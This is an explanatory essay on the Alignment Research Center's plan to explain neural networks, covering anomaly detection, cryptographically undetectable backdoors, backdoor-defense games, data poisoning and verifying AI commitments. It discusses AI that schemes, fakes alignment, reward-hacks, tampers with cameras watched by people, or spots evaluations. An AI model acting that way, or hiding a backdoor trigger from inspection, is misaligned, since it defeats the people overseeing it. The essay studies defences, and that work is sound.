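Christiano answered in 2026 that explanations don't require this kind of choice. ARC used to imagine a separate argument for each quantity it wanted to estimate. In the newer plan, a single network-sized π has to cover all the learned structure, including any scheming the network has learned.

This avoids the choice but requires much more. Matolcsi had asked how ARC would find the important parts of an explanation within a limited budget, and ARC now aims to find the whole explanation. Christiano acknowledges that the change makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC hasn't managed those steps even for an AlgZoo network with 432 weights.

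ARC still has some choice about which facts to learn from the data. Christiano proposes learning everything needed to predict the network's loss. The network learned by reducing that loss, so he expects these facts to include at least everything the network could have learned about its environment. The facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth could then stay separate, as they are in the network. But a preference for simple facts favors gravity, which covers both, so ARC would still need some limit on how hard to look for simpler facts.

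### Tools, people and goals

A model that runs code in a Python interpreter succeeds partly because the interpreter works, and a model that searches the web depends on what other people have written. An explanation built from the weights can't include the contents of the internet. While Matolcsi was at ARC, the team concluded that an explanation could at best contain as much information about such things as the model does. He objected that this might explain only why the model predicts it will succeed, whereas ARC wanted to explain why it does succeed.

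Christiano says the goal is still to explain the actual success. ARC would learn facts about the environment from data, such as the fact that a calculator gives accurate results. It would represent these facts with the same flexible methods that machine learning uses, and judge them by how well they predict various intermediate quantities.

For example, suppose a model answers arithmetic questions by using a calculator. An analysis of its weights might show that it enters the question correctly 97% of the time and copies the result correctly 99% of the time. Observation might show that the calculator is right 99.9% of the time. If errors in the three steps are independent, the model should be right about 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 95.9% of the time. This predicts real accuracy, so it answers Matolcsi's objection. But the calculator's figure comes from sampling, so the explanation would not reveal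 a failure on one particular sum that nobody had tried.

People and other AI systems are harder to explain than calculators, because we usually predict them from their goals. A shopper expects food on the shelves because the shop employs competent people whose job is to put it there. Matolcsi thinks there is no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents, so ARC's explanations will have to contain steps like this.

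Such a step can hide what ARC wants to detect. In an example from an earlier ARC report, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people check on the diamond through cameras. One explanation for why the cameras show a diamond is that the AI is competent and has the goal of making them show one. This explanation holds whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Matolcsi never learned which steps of this kind ARC would accept.

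Christiano's general position is that ARC has to explain the network's behavior through its mechanisms, which rules out this shortcut for the network under study. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, he says that the estimator would never output the claim that a chess network is not trying to win. It would instead assign a lower probability of winning to games where the network isn't trying, because the explanation would include the mechanism by which trying leads to wins.

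The shortcut remains a problem if the guarding AI hires people or builds another AI to do the job. Christiano agrees with Matolcsi that relying on the goals of those people or that AI would be dangerous. He replies that the guarding AI would also be uncertain whether its new AI was aligned, and that ARC has never promised to align every future system. ARC aims to align AI systems of the current kind, and would offer its techniques to AI researchers as it does to human ones. This limit is reasonable, but it means that an assurance about one network would not cover the people it hires or the AIs it builds.

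### Models that already exist

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then post-trained for particular uses. ARC would have to start building its explanation during pretraining, before anyone knows which behaviors will matter. It would first explain why the model predicts text well. During post-training, it would turn this into explanations of more specific behavior, such as why the diamond appears safe.

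This might work because pretraining gives a model general abilities that a little post-training can direct to specific tasks, and an explanation of those abilities might adapt just as easily. Matolcsi accepts this is possible in theory but finds it daunting. He thinks that if a company wanted to keep using an existing model, ARC might have to ask the company to train a new one from scratch. Christiano's newer plan has the same difficulty, because ARC would still learn π during training.

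### Estimating behavior on an unknown distribution

In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Winer sketches how to combine learned facts with mechanistic estimates. One would first fit a description of the data source to the available samples, then compute mechanistically how the network behaves on inputs from that source.

Winer's simplest case is a single number x that follows a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1 and the network fails whenever x is above 3. If the true mean is 0, the true failure rate is about 0.135%. Testers who have T = 1,000 samples could use them in two ways:

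- **Run the network on every sample and count the failures.** The typical error is √(0.00135 × 0.99865/1,000), or about 0.116 percentage points, which is almost as large as the failure rate itself.
- **Use the samples to estimate the mean, then compute the failure rate.** The typical error in the mean is 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032. A small error in the mean changes the computed failure rate by about 0.0044 times as much, so the typical error in the rate is only about 0.014 percentage points.

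The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T for both methods, but fitting the mean makes it about 69 times smaller than counting failures does. Counting failures would therefore take about 69,000 samples to be as accurate as fitting the mean with 1,000.

The gain depends on knowing that the distribution is normal. Suppose one input in ten thousand came from a different distribution and contained a phrase that made the network fail. A thousand samples would miss all such inputs about 90% of the time, and the fitted curve would not account for them. Winer recognizes that the method needs some prior assumptions about the source. These could be as simple as a normal distribution with unknown parameters, or could describe a generative network that turns random noise into realistic data. If the matching sampling principle is true, he expects the method to beat sampling even in far more complicated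 cases, with fewer samples and less computation.

Winer considers it safe to learn about the data from samples, as long as the analysis of the model is mechanistic. This may seem to break ARC's rule that an estimator must never assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones, but he replies that some facts can only come from observation, such as how many users ask for homework help and how many want relationship advice. He also argues that training may have optimized the model to fool people, whereas nothing has optimized nature to do so. His argument seems right for users' ordinary habits, but it is less convincing for inputs from people who want the network to fail, since they can keep those inputs out of the sample.

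As of June 2026, ARC had spent very little time on these problems. Winer wrote that within a few months the problems had changed from something ARC didn't know how to approach into a series of bounded technical questions.

### When the data source is itself a trained network

A bell curve can't adequately model human writing. The most realistic imitations come from large trained networks, so the fitted source would probably have to be one too. One advantage is that a network that turns random noise into text is a precise mathematical object. Given a catastrophe detector, it is then a purely computational question how often the model causes a catastrophe on inputs from this source.

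Somebody has to train the source on real text, so to estimate the model's behavior mechanistically, ARC would also have to explain the source, which is full of regularities like "Obama" after "Barack". A participant in the discussion of Matolcsi's criticism concluded that a formal input distribution just moves the problem to the network that generates it. The extra work may be manageable, because ARC could build an explanation of the source during its training, as it plans to do for other networks.

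On Christiano's current view, a finished source is just another program, and ARC should be able to explain how it works. But analyzing the source cannot establish that it resembles the real world. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano accepts that ARC will have to describe the world with learned hypotheses about the data, and that it will need those hypotheses to generalize well. He sees an advantage over other approaches in that ARC would not have to trust an agent trained to get high scores to keep behaving well in new situations.

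This separation would be valuable, but it isn't enough for worst-case claims. Winer's reason for trusting samples from nature doesn't fully apply to a trained source, because training optimized the source to look like real data. An estimate of a rare failure also depends on the probability the source assigns to the inputs that trigger it. If the training data contained no such inputs, that probability comes from how the source happens to generalize.

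Hilton at first hoped to develop a framework for heuristic arguments and apply it to neural networks before tackling the problem of real data. After further discussion, he agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic alignment application can avoid this problem, because any model that might be dangerous will have learned from real data. He still expects the problem to become much more concrete once ARC has a working notion of explanation, but he now thinks it is worth doing some work on both in parallel.

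### The right result for the wrong reason

ARC has also hoped to use explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag cases where a network produces a familiar result for an unfamiliar reason. In the vault example, developers would first obtain an explanation of why the AI's actions usually lead to a diamond on camera. If the AI later tampered with the cameras, they would still show a diamond, but the explanation would no longer account for it, so the detector would raise an alarm.

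A working detector would address both deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide its real aims, and reward hacking, in which it gets high scores by illegitimate means. But in June 2026, Winer wrote in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) overview that nobody had turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or found serious evidence for it. He couldn't say how it would work and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC had mostly postponed work on the idea while it tried to understand why models perform well.

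False alarms are among Hilton's main worries about ARC's plans. A network may also use an unfamiliar mechanism to handle a harmless new situation, and the detector would somehow have to distinguish this from tampering. Christiano hopes to define the presence of a diamond as the property that causes certain regularities in what people observe. He has some ideas about why this should work, but calls them far from a complete story.

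### The odds of success

Matolcsi gives the ambitious agenda about a 0% chance of working. He admits that this might sound overconfident, but says that so much is at stake that he would have stayed at ARC if he had thought the chance was any higher. The number therefore partly reflects his decision to leave. He recalls that his colleagues usually put the chance at 10–20%. He still sees a decent chance that the research will produce some useful empirical technique along the way.

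In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Success would mean finding explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, including networks trained on real-world data. The explanations would have to answer questions about behavior that sampling can't. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

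Other labs have turned away from complete explanation. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that disappointing progress had led them to focus on safety problems where partial understanding is enough. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

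Christiano's forecast of 6 to 12 months means that if ARC's approach fails, the failure could well be clear by the end of 2027. The evidence will come mostly from purely computational problems, because ARC has left real data to what he calls phase 2. He expects that if the agenda fails, it will probably fail on the computational problems too. Matolcsi fears that these problems avoid the questions that worry him most, but he would be extremely impressed by a method that could explain several networks solving different algorithmic tasks. Such a method would give him hope of extending it to real data.

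## What if the network or its explanation was built to mislead?

Neural networks can be hard to explain even without deliberate obfuscation, which probably makes them harder to explain. A dishonest developer, or an intruder in an honest developer's systems, might want a network that passes every inspection and then misbehaves when triggered. ARC's estimators work from the weights, so it matters whether a deliberately hidden behavior can be detected in the finished weights.

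### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If some standard beliefs in cryptography are right, a network's trained weights sometimes reveal nothing about whether it has a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on applications the bank kept back for testing, but the company has planted a backdoor and kept a secret key. Anyone with the key can get the decision they want by making a tiny change to any application, such as changing the last digits of the amount requested.

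The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honest one noticeably better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove three versions of this result, each of which depends on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard.

| Kind of classifier | What the tester may see | What the tester can't do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
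| Any | Answers to chosen inputs | Find an input where the backdoored and original classifiers differ | One-way functions exist |
| One hidden layer of random cosine features | Weights, training data and the random numbers used | Tell whether there is a backdoor | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU features | The same | The same | Finding a hidden pattern in random data (sparse PCA, or planted clique) is hard |

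A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can build digital signatures from any such function. In the first version, finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature, even for a tester who reads the weights, although that tester might notice that the network contains a signature checker. A mechanistic estimator could have an advantage here because it doesn't need an example of the failure.

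The other two versions hide the existence of the backdoor. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. These results cover a narrow class of networks, in which the first layer is random and only the output layer is trained. Developers normally go on to train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive that. But they show that the signature-based kind can survive any amount of further training by gradient descent.

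These results also limit formal verification. Suppose an honest training method always produced networks that tiny input changes can't fool, and someone could plant a backdoor in them that no efficient test could detect. An efficient, sound verifier would never certify the backdoored networks as robust. If it regularly certified the honest ones, it could be used to detect the backdoor, so it would have to return "unknown" for almost all of the honest networks.

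The same reasoning applies to an efficient estimator that receives only the weights, so its estimates for honest and backdoored networks have to look alike. A short explanation may still exist, since it could include the secret key, but nobody could work it out from the finished network.

### Do the new attacks on lattices matter?

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The proof for cosine features assumes that at least one of two lattice problems is too hard for any efficient quantum algorithm. One is to estimate the length of the shortest step between grid points, and the other is to find a full set of short steps in independent directions. Much of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, also relies on problems of this kind being hard.

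On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a faster quantum attack on some lattice problems. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the attack with unreleased Claude models. The attack works on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical earlier attacks ignore this structure and treat module lattices like any others.

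The new attack does not threaten systems now in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of 21 cryptographers, estimates that the attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the current US standards. The advance is that the number of operations grows slowly as the structured parts of the lattice get larger.

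That alone would not protect the backdoor result, because undetectability is also a claim about how the computation required grows. The result is safe because its assumption is about arbitrary lattices, so an algorithm that refuted it would have to work on all of them, including those with no special structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, by quantum or ordinary computers, and CIRG regards other findings in the same release as evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. The assumption for ReLU features does not involve lattices.

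On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published details, but say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the US post-quantum standards. The signature-based backdoor requires only that some one-way function exists, so it would still work if particular cryptographic systems were broken. All three results therefore stand as of early December 2026.

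### What obfuscation can hide

Indistinguishability obfuscation is a more general way to hide how a program works. It uses an efficient algorithm to turn a circuit into a scrambled one with the same behavior. If two circuits of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can determine which one a scrambled version came from.

For example, one circuit might calculate all its answers by a general rule. A second might use the same rule except on one special input, for which it looks up a stored answer, the same one the rule would give. Anyone reading the two circuits could see which one has the special case, but obfuscation would hide this from any efficient algorithm. Changing the stored answer would turn the special case into a backdoor.

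Most cryptographers believe that such obfuscation is possible, and in 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Winer concludes that standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone obfuscated a network's weights this way. That would take a determined adversary, because ordinary training does not run an obfuscator. An obfuscated network would also probably look unlike anything training produces. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this kind of obfuscation is not strong enough by itself to make a backdoored network pass for an honestly trained one.

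### A game between an attacker and a defender

Since it can be impossible to tell whether a network has a backdoor, ARC asked an easier question: can a defender at least recognize the trigger when it arrives? Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an honest function f from a known class.
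2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

The defender sees a complete description of the function. The main constraint on the attacker is that the backdoor has to work for a random trigger, drawn after f is chosen. Without this rule, the attacker could start with a function that treats the trigger as special, then move that special treatment to another input to create f*. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would see a function with one special input and have to judge an unrelated input, so it could only guess.

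With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the lowest probability of losing the defender can achieve is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to a maximum of one half. Defense therefore works when the backdoor affects a fraction of inputs far smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

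The defender's winning strategy is to learn a fresh copy of the function from random examples, use the copy to predict the answer for the suspicious input, and compare the prediction with the function's own answer. Suppose the VC dimension is a million, the backdoor affects one input in a billion, and the defender draws about 200 million examples. The chance that they include any altered input is at most one in five, and if they include none, the prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. Repeating this with new examples and taking a majority vote gives the defender at least a 98.5% chance of winning.

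The prediction step takes exponential time. An efficient defender can use the same strategy only if an efficient algorithm can learn functions of that class from examples. Assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the paper proves that for general circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, even though the backdoor changes the answer for only one input.

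The gap between the two kinds of defender is large. Circuits with 100 input bits and descriptions of up to a million bits have a VC dimension of at most about a million. A backdoor on one input has an ε of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the product of the two is at most about 10⁻²⁴, and a defender with unlimited time would almost never lose. The theorem is asymptotic and doesn't cover any particular size, but it means that the weights can contain the information needed to spot the trigger even when a defender with limited time can't extract it.

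### Defenses that use structure

Some classes, such as decision trees, are much easier to defend. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes 40 bits to reach receives one input in 2⁴⁰. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a leaf at least that deep.

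Suppose a backdoor changes the answer for fewer than one input in 2⁸⁰. Every input that follows the trigger's path in both the honest and the backdoored tree gets a changed answer. For these inputs to be so rare, the two paths must add up to more than 80 questions, so at least one is longer than 40. The trigger is random, so it is very unlikely to follow a path that long in the honest tree. The defender can therefore run the given tree once on the suspicious input and raise an alarm if it reaches a very deep leaf.

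Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it uses how the tree computes its answer and needs no other inputs. In its account of its research, ARC compares such defenses to heuristic explanations, and backdoors to deceptive alignment. The backdoor's trigger corresponds to a cue that the model is no longer in training. The analogy is imperfect because nobody chooses that cue at random. Defenses that learn a fresh copy are also less convincing against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process produced the deception.

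Mechanistic defenses may need to do more than look for a component that receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read, whom the paper thanks for the example, found a logical formula that differs from a simpler one only on a single trigger input. Each of its gates receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so none behaves unusually on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare event, but a defender would have to know which rewriting to try. It is also unknown whether an efficient defense exists for shallow circuits, a class between decision trees and general circuits.

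### Recording structure as it forms

ARC plans to counter obfuscation by building the explanation during training, adding each new structure as it enters the weights. Christiano and colleagues point out that their impossibility proof would fail against a defender with this kind of access, because the attacker builds the backdoored function from a secret key, and a defender who had seen the original key could easily detect the trigger.

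Winer expects the record to cover what the network has learned as well as how it computes. If a harmful plan relies on a scientific fact that the model has discovered but no human knows, that fact would have entered the explanation when the model learned it, so the estimated probability of catastrophe could take it into account. Extracting all such facts from the finished model may be completely infeasible. Winer agrees that, very loosely, ARC would be training a second model that it knows to be honest.

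The plan requires a record of the whole training run and compute comparable to that used in training. In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, the explaining algorithm E gets this record from the run's random seed. ARC has no such algorithm for a network of practical size.

The record must also be honest, including about the source of the random numbers, as the attacks on random-feature networks show. If E received the true random bits that a dishonest company used to generate its secret key, it would have the information it needed to find the backdoor. But if the company passed off its doctored numbers as ordinary random draws, E would detect nothing unusual, because no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two. ARC's guarantee would not help, because it is an average over random seeds and the company did not choose its numbers at random.

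Goldwasser and colleagues describe some partial remedies. The client could supply the random numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly using a method that works if at least one server is honest. Cryptographic proofs could then show that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Producing these proofs takes considerably more work than the training itself, which would add to the work of building the explanation. The client must also be able to specify the algorithm. If the client is paying for the company's expertise in designing the training, the problem is much harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave it open.

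An outsider could also poison the training data by planting examples that teach the network a trigger. Even a perfectly accurate record of the training run would then begin with corrupted data. E might still record the resulting structure, but the estimate would also depend on how often the trigger is expected to occur. Winer argues that it is safe to learn about the world from samples, but he makes an exception for data poisoning.

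### Can anyone check the explanation?

The explanation π could be false. In the main version of the matching sampling principle, the estimator G does not check π, so a false explanation could produce a wrong estimate without warning. ARC gives two reasons for accepting this.

The first is that the "train and explain" version already guarantees accuracy, on average over the randomness of training. If E is known to produce good explanations, checking each one adds little. This is reasonable for a developer who runs E on its own network, but the guarantee is about the procedure, so it doesn't cover an explanation that somebody else wrote.

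The second reason is that some true facts about a network may have no short proof. Suppose the training algorithm tries a huge number of random weight settings and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E has access to the search, so it can report that the average is high. But it can't give a short proof, so G has to accept the report without one.

ARC's extreme example is an unlucky random function. Suppose the weights θ are a string of 432 bits, and each string gives an unrelated random function that answers 0 or 1 for every 20-bit input. There are 1,048,576 inputs, so a typical function's average answer is within about 0.0005 of one half. But there are 2⁴³² functions, and the most extreme is about 24 times further away, with an average of roughly 0.512 (or 0.488). Suppose someone has selected a function with an average of 0.512.

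If π contains only the claim that the function is random, G's estimate will be close to 0.5. Running 10,000 inputs barely changes the estimate, because G doesn't use the results to predict the outputs on untried inputs. The error is about 0.012, whereas sampling with 10,000 runs has a typical error of 0.005. G can match sampling at this budget only if π includes the claim that the function is an extreme one and G accepts that claim.

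ARC also describes a version in which G would not have to trust such statements. It raises G's time limit from Time(M_θ)/ε² to |θ| × Time(M_θ)/ε², up to a constant. In the example, the limit rises from 10,000 runs to 4.32 million, so G can try all 1,048,576 inputs and get the exact answer. A factor of |θ| is enough in general because choosing the most extreme of 2^|θ| random functions increases the squared deviation by a factor of about |θ|.

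If |θ| is the number of parameters, the cost of this version depends heavily on the size of the network:

| Network | Extra factor | Forward passes in place of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AlgZoo network with 432 parameters | 432 | 4.32 million |
| Model with a trillion parameters | 10¹² | 10¹⁶ |

One forward pass through the AlgZoo network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 4.32 million passes take about 12 billion, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. For the larger model, the check would take far more compute than training. Training on a token takes roughly as much compute as three forward passes, so a run over 20 trillion tokens takes about as much as 6 × 10¹³ passes. The check would need about 170 times that, even if each pass handled only one token. ARC doesn't expect the extra factor of compute to be practical.

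A check that needs less computation may be possible if explanations are compressed versions of the network. π would then be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the exact weights. G could run the program, confirm that the weights match, and base its estimate on π. An explanation of a different network would fail this check immediately.

This would not help with the unlucky random function, because its only short description is "search every function and take the most extreme", which takes far too long to run. The check would also miss omissions. ARC's argument that the estimate would be accurate requires that nobody could efficiently compress π any further, and ARC describes no way to check this. Someone could supply a program that rebuilds every weight correctly but stores the part responsible for a backdoor as if it were random data. The weights would pass the check, and G would treat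 the backdoor as noise.

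## Could a heuristic argument vouch for a committed choice?

Suppose a factory is about to prepay for a year's supply of copper. The supplier uses an AI agent to decide which orders to fill, and promises that the agent will deliver at the agreed price even if the market price doubles. The factory has to decide whether to pay without knowing what the price will do, so it needs to know in advance that in situation S (the price has doubled) the agent's policy is to do X (deliver at the agreed price).

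*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other parties believe that whoever made it will follow through. People usually base this belief on reputation, contracts and courts. They could also base it on an AI agent's weights, which exist before situation S arises and largely determine what the agent will do in it. No published work appears to apply heuristic arguments to commitments, so any answer has to combine ARC's research with the game theory of programs that can read each other.

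### When programs can read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Promising to cooperate doesn't help if nothing makes the players keep their promises.

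In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game by letting each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. One such program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure if all the others tried to minimize that player's payoff.

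Comparing texts is fragile, because a single extra space would end the cooperation. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a program that examines behavior instead. DUPOC searches for a proof of at most k characters that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none.

It isn't obvious what two DUPOCs do when they meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% expected both programs to defect. In fact they cooperate if k is large enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a short derivation for a similar program:

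1. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with a copy of itself.
2. The code shows that if a proof of P exists, then P is true, because the program would find the proof and cooperate.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, so both copies find it and cooperate.

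This version ignores the limit on proof length. Critch had already extended Löb's theorem to limited proof searches in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). In the acknowledgements, Critch credits ARC's Paul Christiano, whose belief that some such result should exist strongly influenced the decision to look for it.

Nobody can exploit a DUPOC, because it cooperates only after proving that the other side will cooperate, and a sound proof system never proves anything false.

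### From proof to estimate

A DUPOC that met a large neural network would probably find no proof and defect. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOCs don't reward opponents whose "spaghetti code" they can't analyze efficiently, even if those opponents would have cooperated. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, so it could support cooperation where a proof search finds no proof. But the number can be wrong, so a program that relied on it could be exploited.

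Randomness alone doesn't cause this problem. Critch and colleagues also describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. With q = 0.95, it is a theorem that two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time, even though their choices are random.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replacing proof with belief. Each of its programs receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. One of them, TauDupocBot, adds up the probabilities of the candidates it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold. For example, it cooperates if the threshold is 90% and the total is 95%. If its opponent is then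 a defector, it gets −1, so unlike DUPOC, it can be exploited.

TauDupocBot isn't told which program it faces, but it can try to prove what each candidate would do. The factory, by contrast, may be able to read the supplier's network but can't prove what the network will do in S, and Duclaux and colleagues leave the extension to neural networks for future work.

### How certain does the factory have to be?

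The factory doesn't need certainty. Suppose it gains 10 if the agent keeps the promise and loses 90 if the agent breaks it. If the chance of default is p, the factory's expected gain is

10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p,

which is positive whenever p is below 10%. A default chance of 3% gives an expected gain of 7, so an estimate that is off by a few percentage points would still lead to the right decision.

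This calculation treats p as fixed, but the supplier may be able to choose it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes a case in which one side can pay to learn exactly what the other side's AI will do. Alice is considering whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI is honest, Alice and the company each gain $25,000, and if not, it takes all her money. If Alice can't find out in advance what the AI will do, she expects theft and keeps her money.

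Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first. If the company were always honest, she would stop paying for simulations, and the company would then be tempted to steal. In the equilibrium where they cooperate, the company instructs its AI to steal 7% of the time. Alice runs the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI without checking. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000, so the simulation benefits both of them.

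A heuristic estimator would usually return a probability rather than a definite action, and this can remove the benefit. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a checking side that learns only how often the AI will cooperate. In the copper example, a supplier with a perfectly reliable agent could let it default 1% of the time and still get the order. The supplier could keep lowering the reliability to 90%, where the factory expects to gain nothing from ordering. If the analysis costs anything, the factory would lose money by paying for it, so it stops checking. The supplier then has no reason to keep any promise, and the factory doesn't order.

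Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that this kind of check can't help in any game where the AI sees the other side's move before acting. This is common with promises, since the supplier's agent will normally know that the factory has paid.

The check can help if the factory also has a safer option and the agent can't tell which option the factory chose. Suppose a more cautious order would gain 5 or lose 20. At 90% reliability, the cautious order is worth 2.5 and the full order is worth nothing. At 93.3%, both are worth about 3.3, and the full order is better only above that point. A supplier that wants full orders therefore has to stay above 93.3%, rather than just above the 90% at which a full order breaks even, so the factory keeps some of the gain.

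Both papers assume that the checking side accepts any deal worth taking once it has seen the result. A factory that could bind itself to reject any default chance above 1% would do better, since the supplier would have to meet that standard and the factory would gain at least 9. But this threshold is itself a commitment that the supplier would have to believe.

### When is running the network enough?

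A network's output depends only on its weights, its input and any random numbers it uses. If the factory can reproduce the input that the agent would receive in S, it can run the network on that input. One run is enough if the network uses no random numbers. Otherwise, 29 runs without a default show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of default is below 10%. A heuristic argument is useful only when such a test is impossible or could miss what matters.

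| What S is like | What running the network shows | What an estimate from the weights could add |
|---|---|---|
| One input that the factory can reproduce | The answer, or a good estimate of the default rate | Almost nothing |
| Many inputs, and only the average matters | A good estimate from a random sample | Possibly a lower cost |
| Many inputs, and someone may choose the worst | Little about rare failures | Evidence about failures that no sample contains |
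| Inputs that the factory can't imitate convincingly | Possibly only how the agent behaves in tests | Evidence about how it behaves in the real situation |

The last row may be the most important. In S, the agent might see weeks of market news, messages from other buyers and live websites it can check. The factory could write a prompt announcing that the price has doubled, but a capable agent might notice that the prompt is a test. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems are already fully aware when they are being evaluated.

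Duclaux and colleagues make a related point about black-box testing, which observes only a program's outputs. A player can change what its program does on every input outside the test set without the tester noticing. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish test inputs from those in the actual interaction.

As in Hilton's example of the model that misbehaves in 2032, an estimator wouldn't have to fool the agent. The factory would only need an input distribution that gives realistic cases of S a reasonable probability.

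### How precise does the estimate have to be?

The factory needs the chance of default given S, which is

P(default given S) = P(S and default) / P(S).

Suppose S accounts for one in a billion of the agent's inputs, so P(S) = 10⁻⁹. If the agent defaults in 3% of these cases, the joint probability in the numerator is 3 × 10⁻¹¹. An estimator that is too high by 10⁻¹⁰ returns 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and dividing by 10⁻⁹ gives a default chance of 13%, which makes a good deal look like one the factory should reject. To get within one percentage point, the estimator's error must be at most 10⁻¹¹, even if P(S) is known exactly.

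Asking about S directly avoids the division. In the matching sampling principle, the estimator produces an estimate for a context c, which could describe the doubled price, while the remaining randomness x covers everything else. But ARC's conjecture covers only the average error over random contexts. Suppose a network breaks its promises 1% of the time in a typical context, and the estimator has a budget of 10,000 runs. The permitted average squared error is then about 10⁻⁶. If S is one context in a billion, a completely wrong estimate for S adds at most 10⁻⁹ to that average, so the estimator could satisfy the principle and still be useless to the factory.

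It would be better to make every context a version of S, with different prices, news reports and rival offers. S would no longer be rare, and the error would be averaged over the cases that matter. The explanation would also have to cover the parts of the network that matter in S, even if they were almost never active during training.

### What can the factory ask?

As the chess example from *Returning to ARC* illustrates, the estimator would give the probability of a stated event, such as a win, not an intention. This is mostly an advantage for a commitment. The factory can ask how likely the agent is to approve the shipment within ten days when the price has doubled, without having to decide whether the agent is honest or what it wants. If the agent secretly plans to sell the copper elsewhere, that probability should fall, provided the explanation includes the mechanism behind the plan.

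Another of Christiano's chess examples is even closer to a promise, because "never make an illegal move" is a commitment that a short program can check. He expects ARC's methods, given the rules of chess, to estimate how often a network would attempt an illegal move more efficiently than sampling can. They should also make it easier to find positions where the network would attempt one, although this might take some extra chess-specific work.

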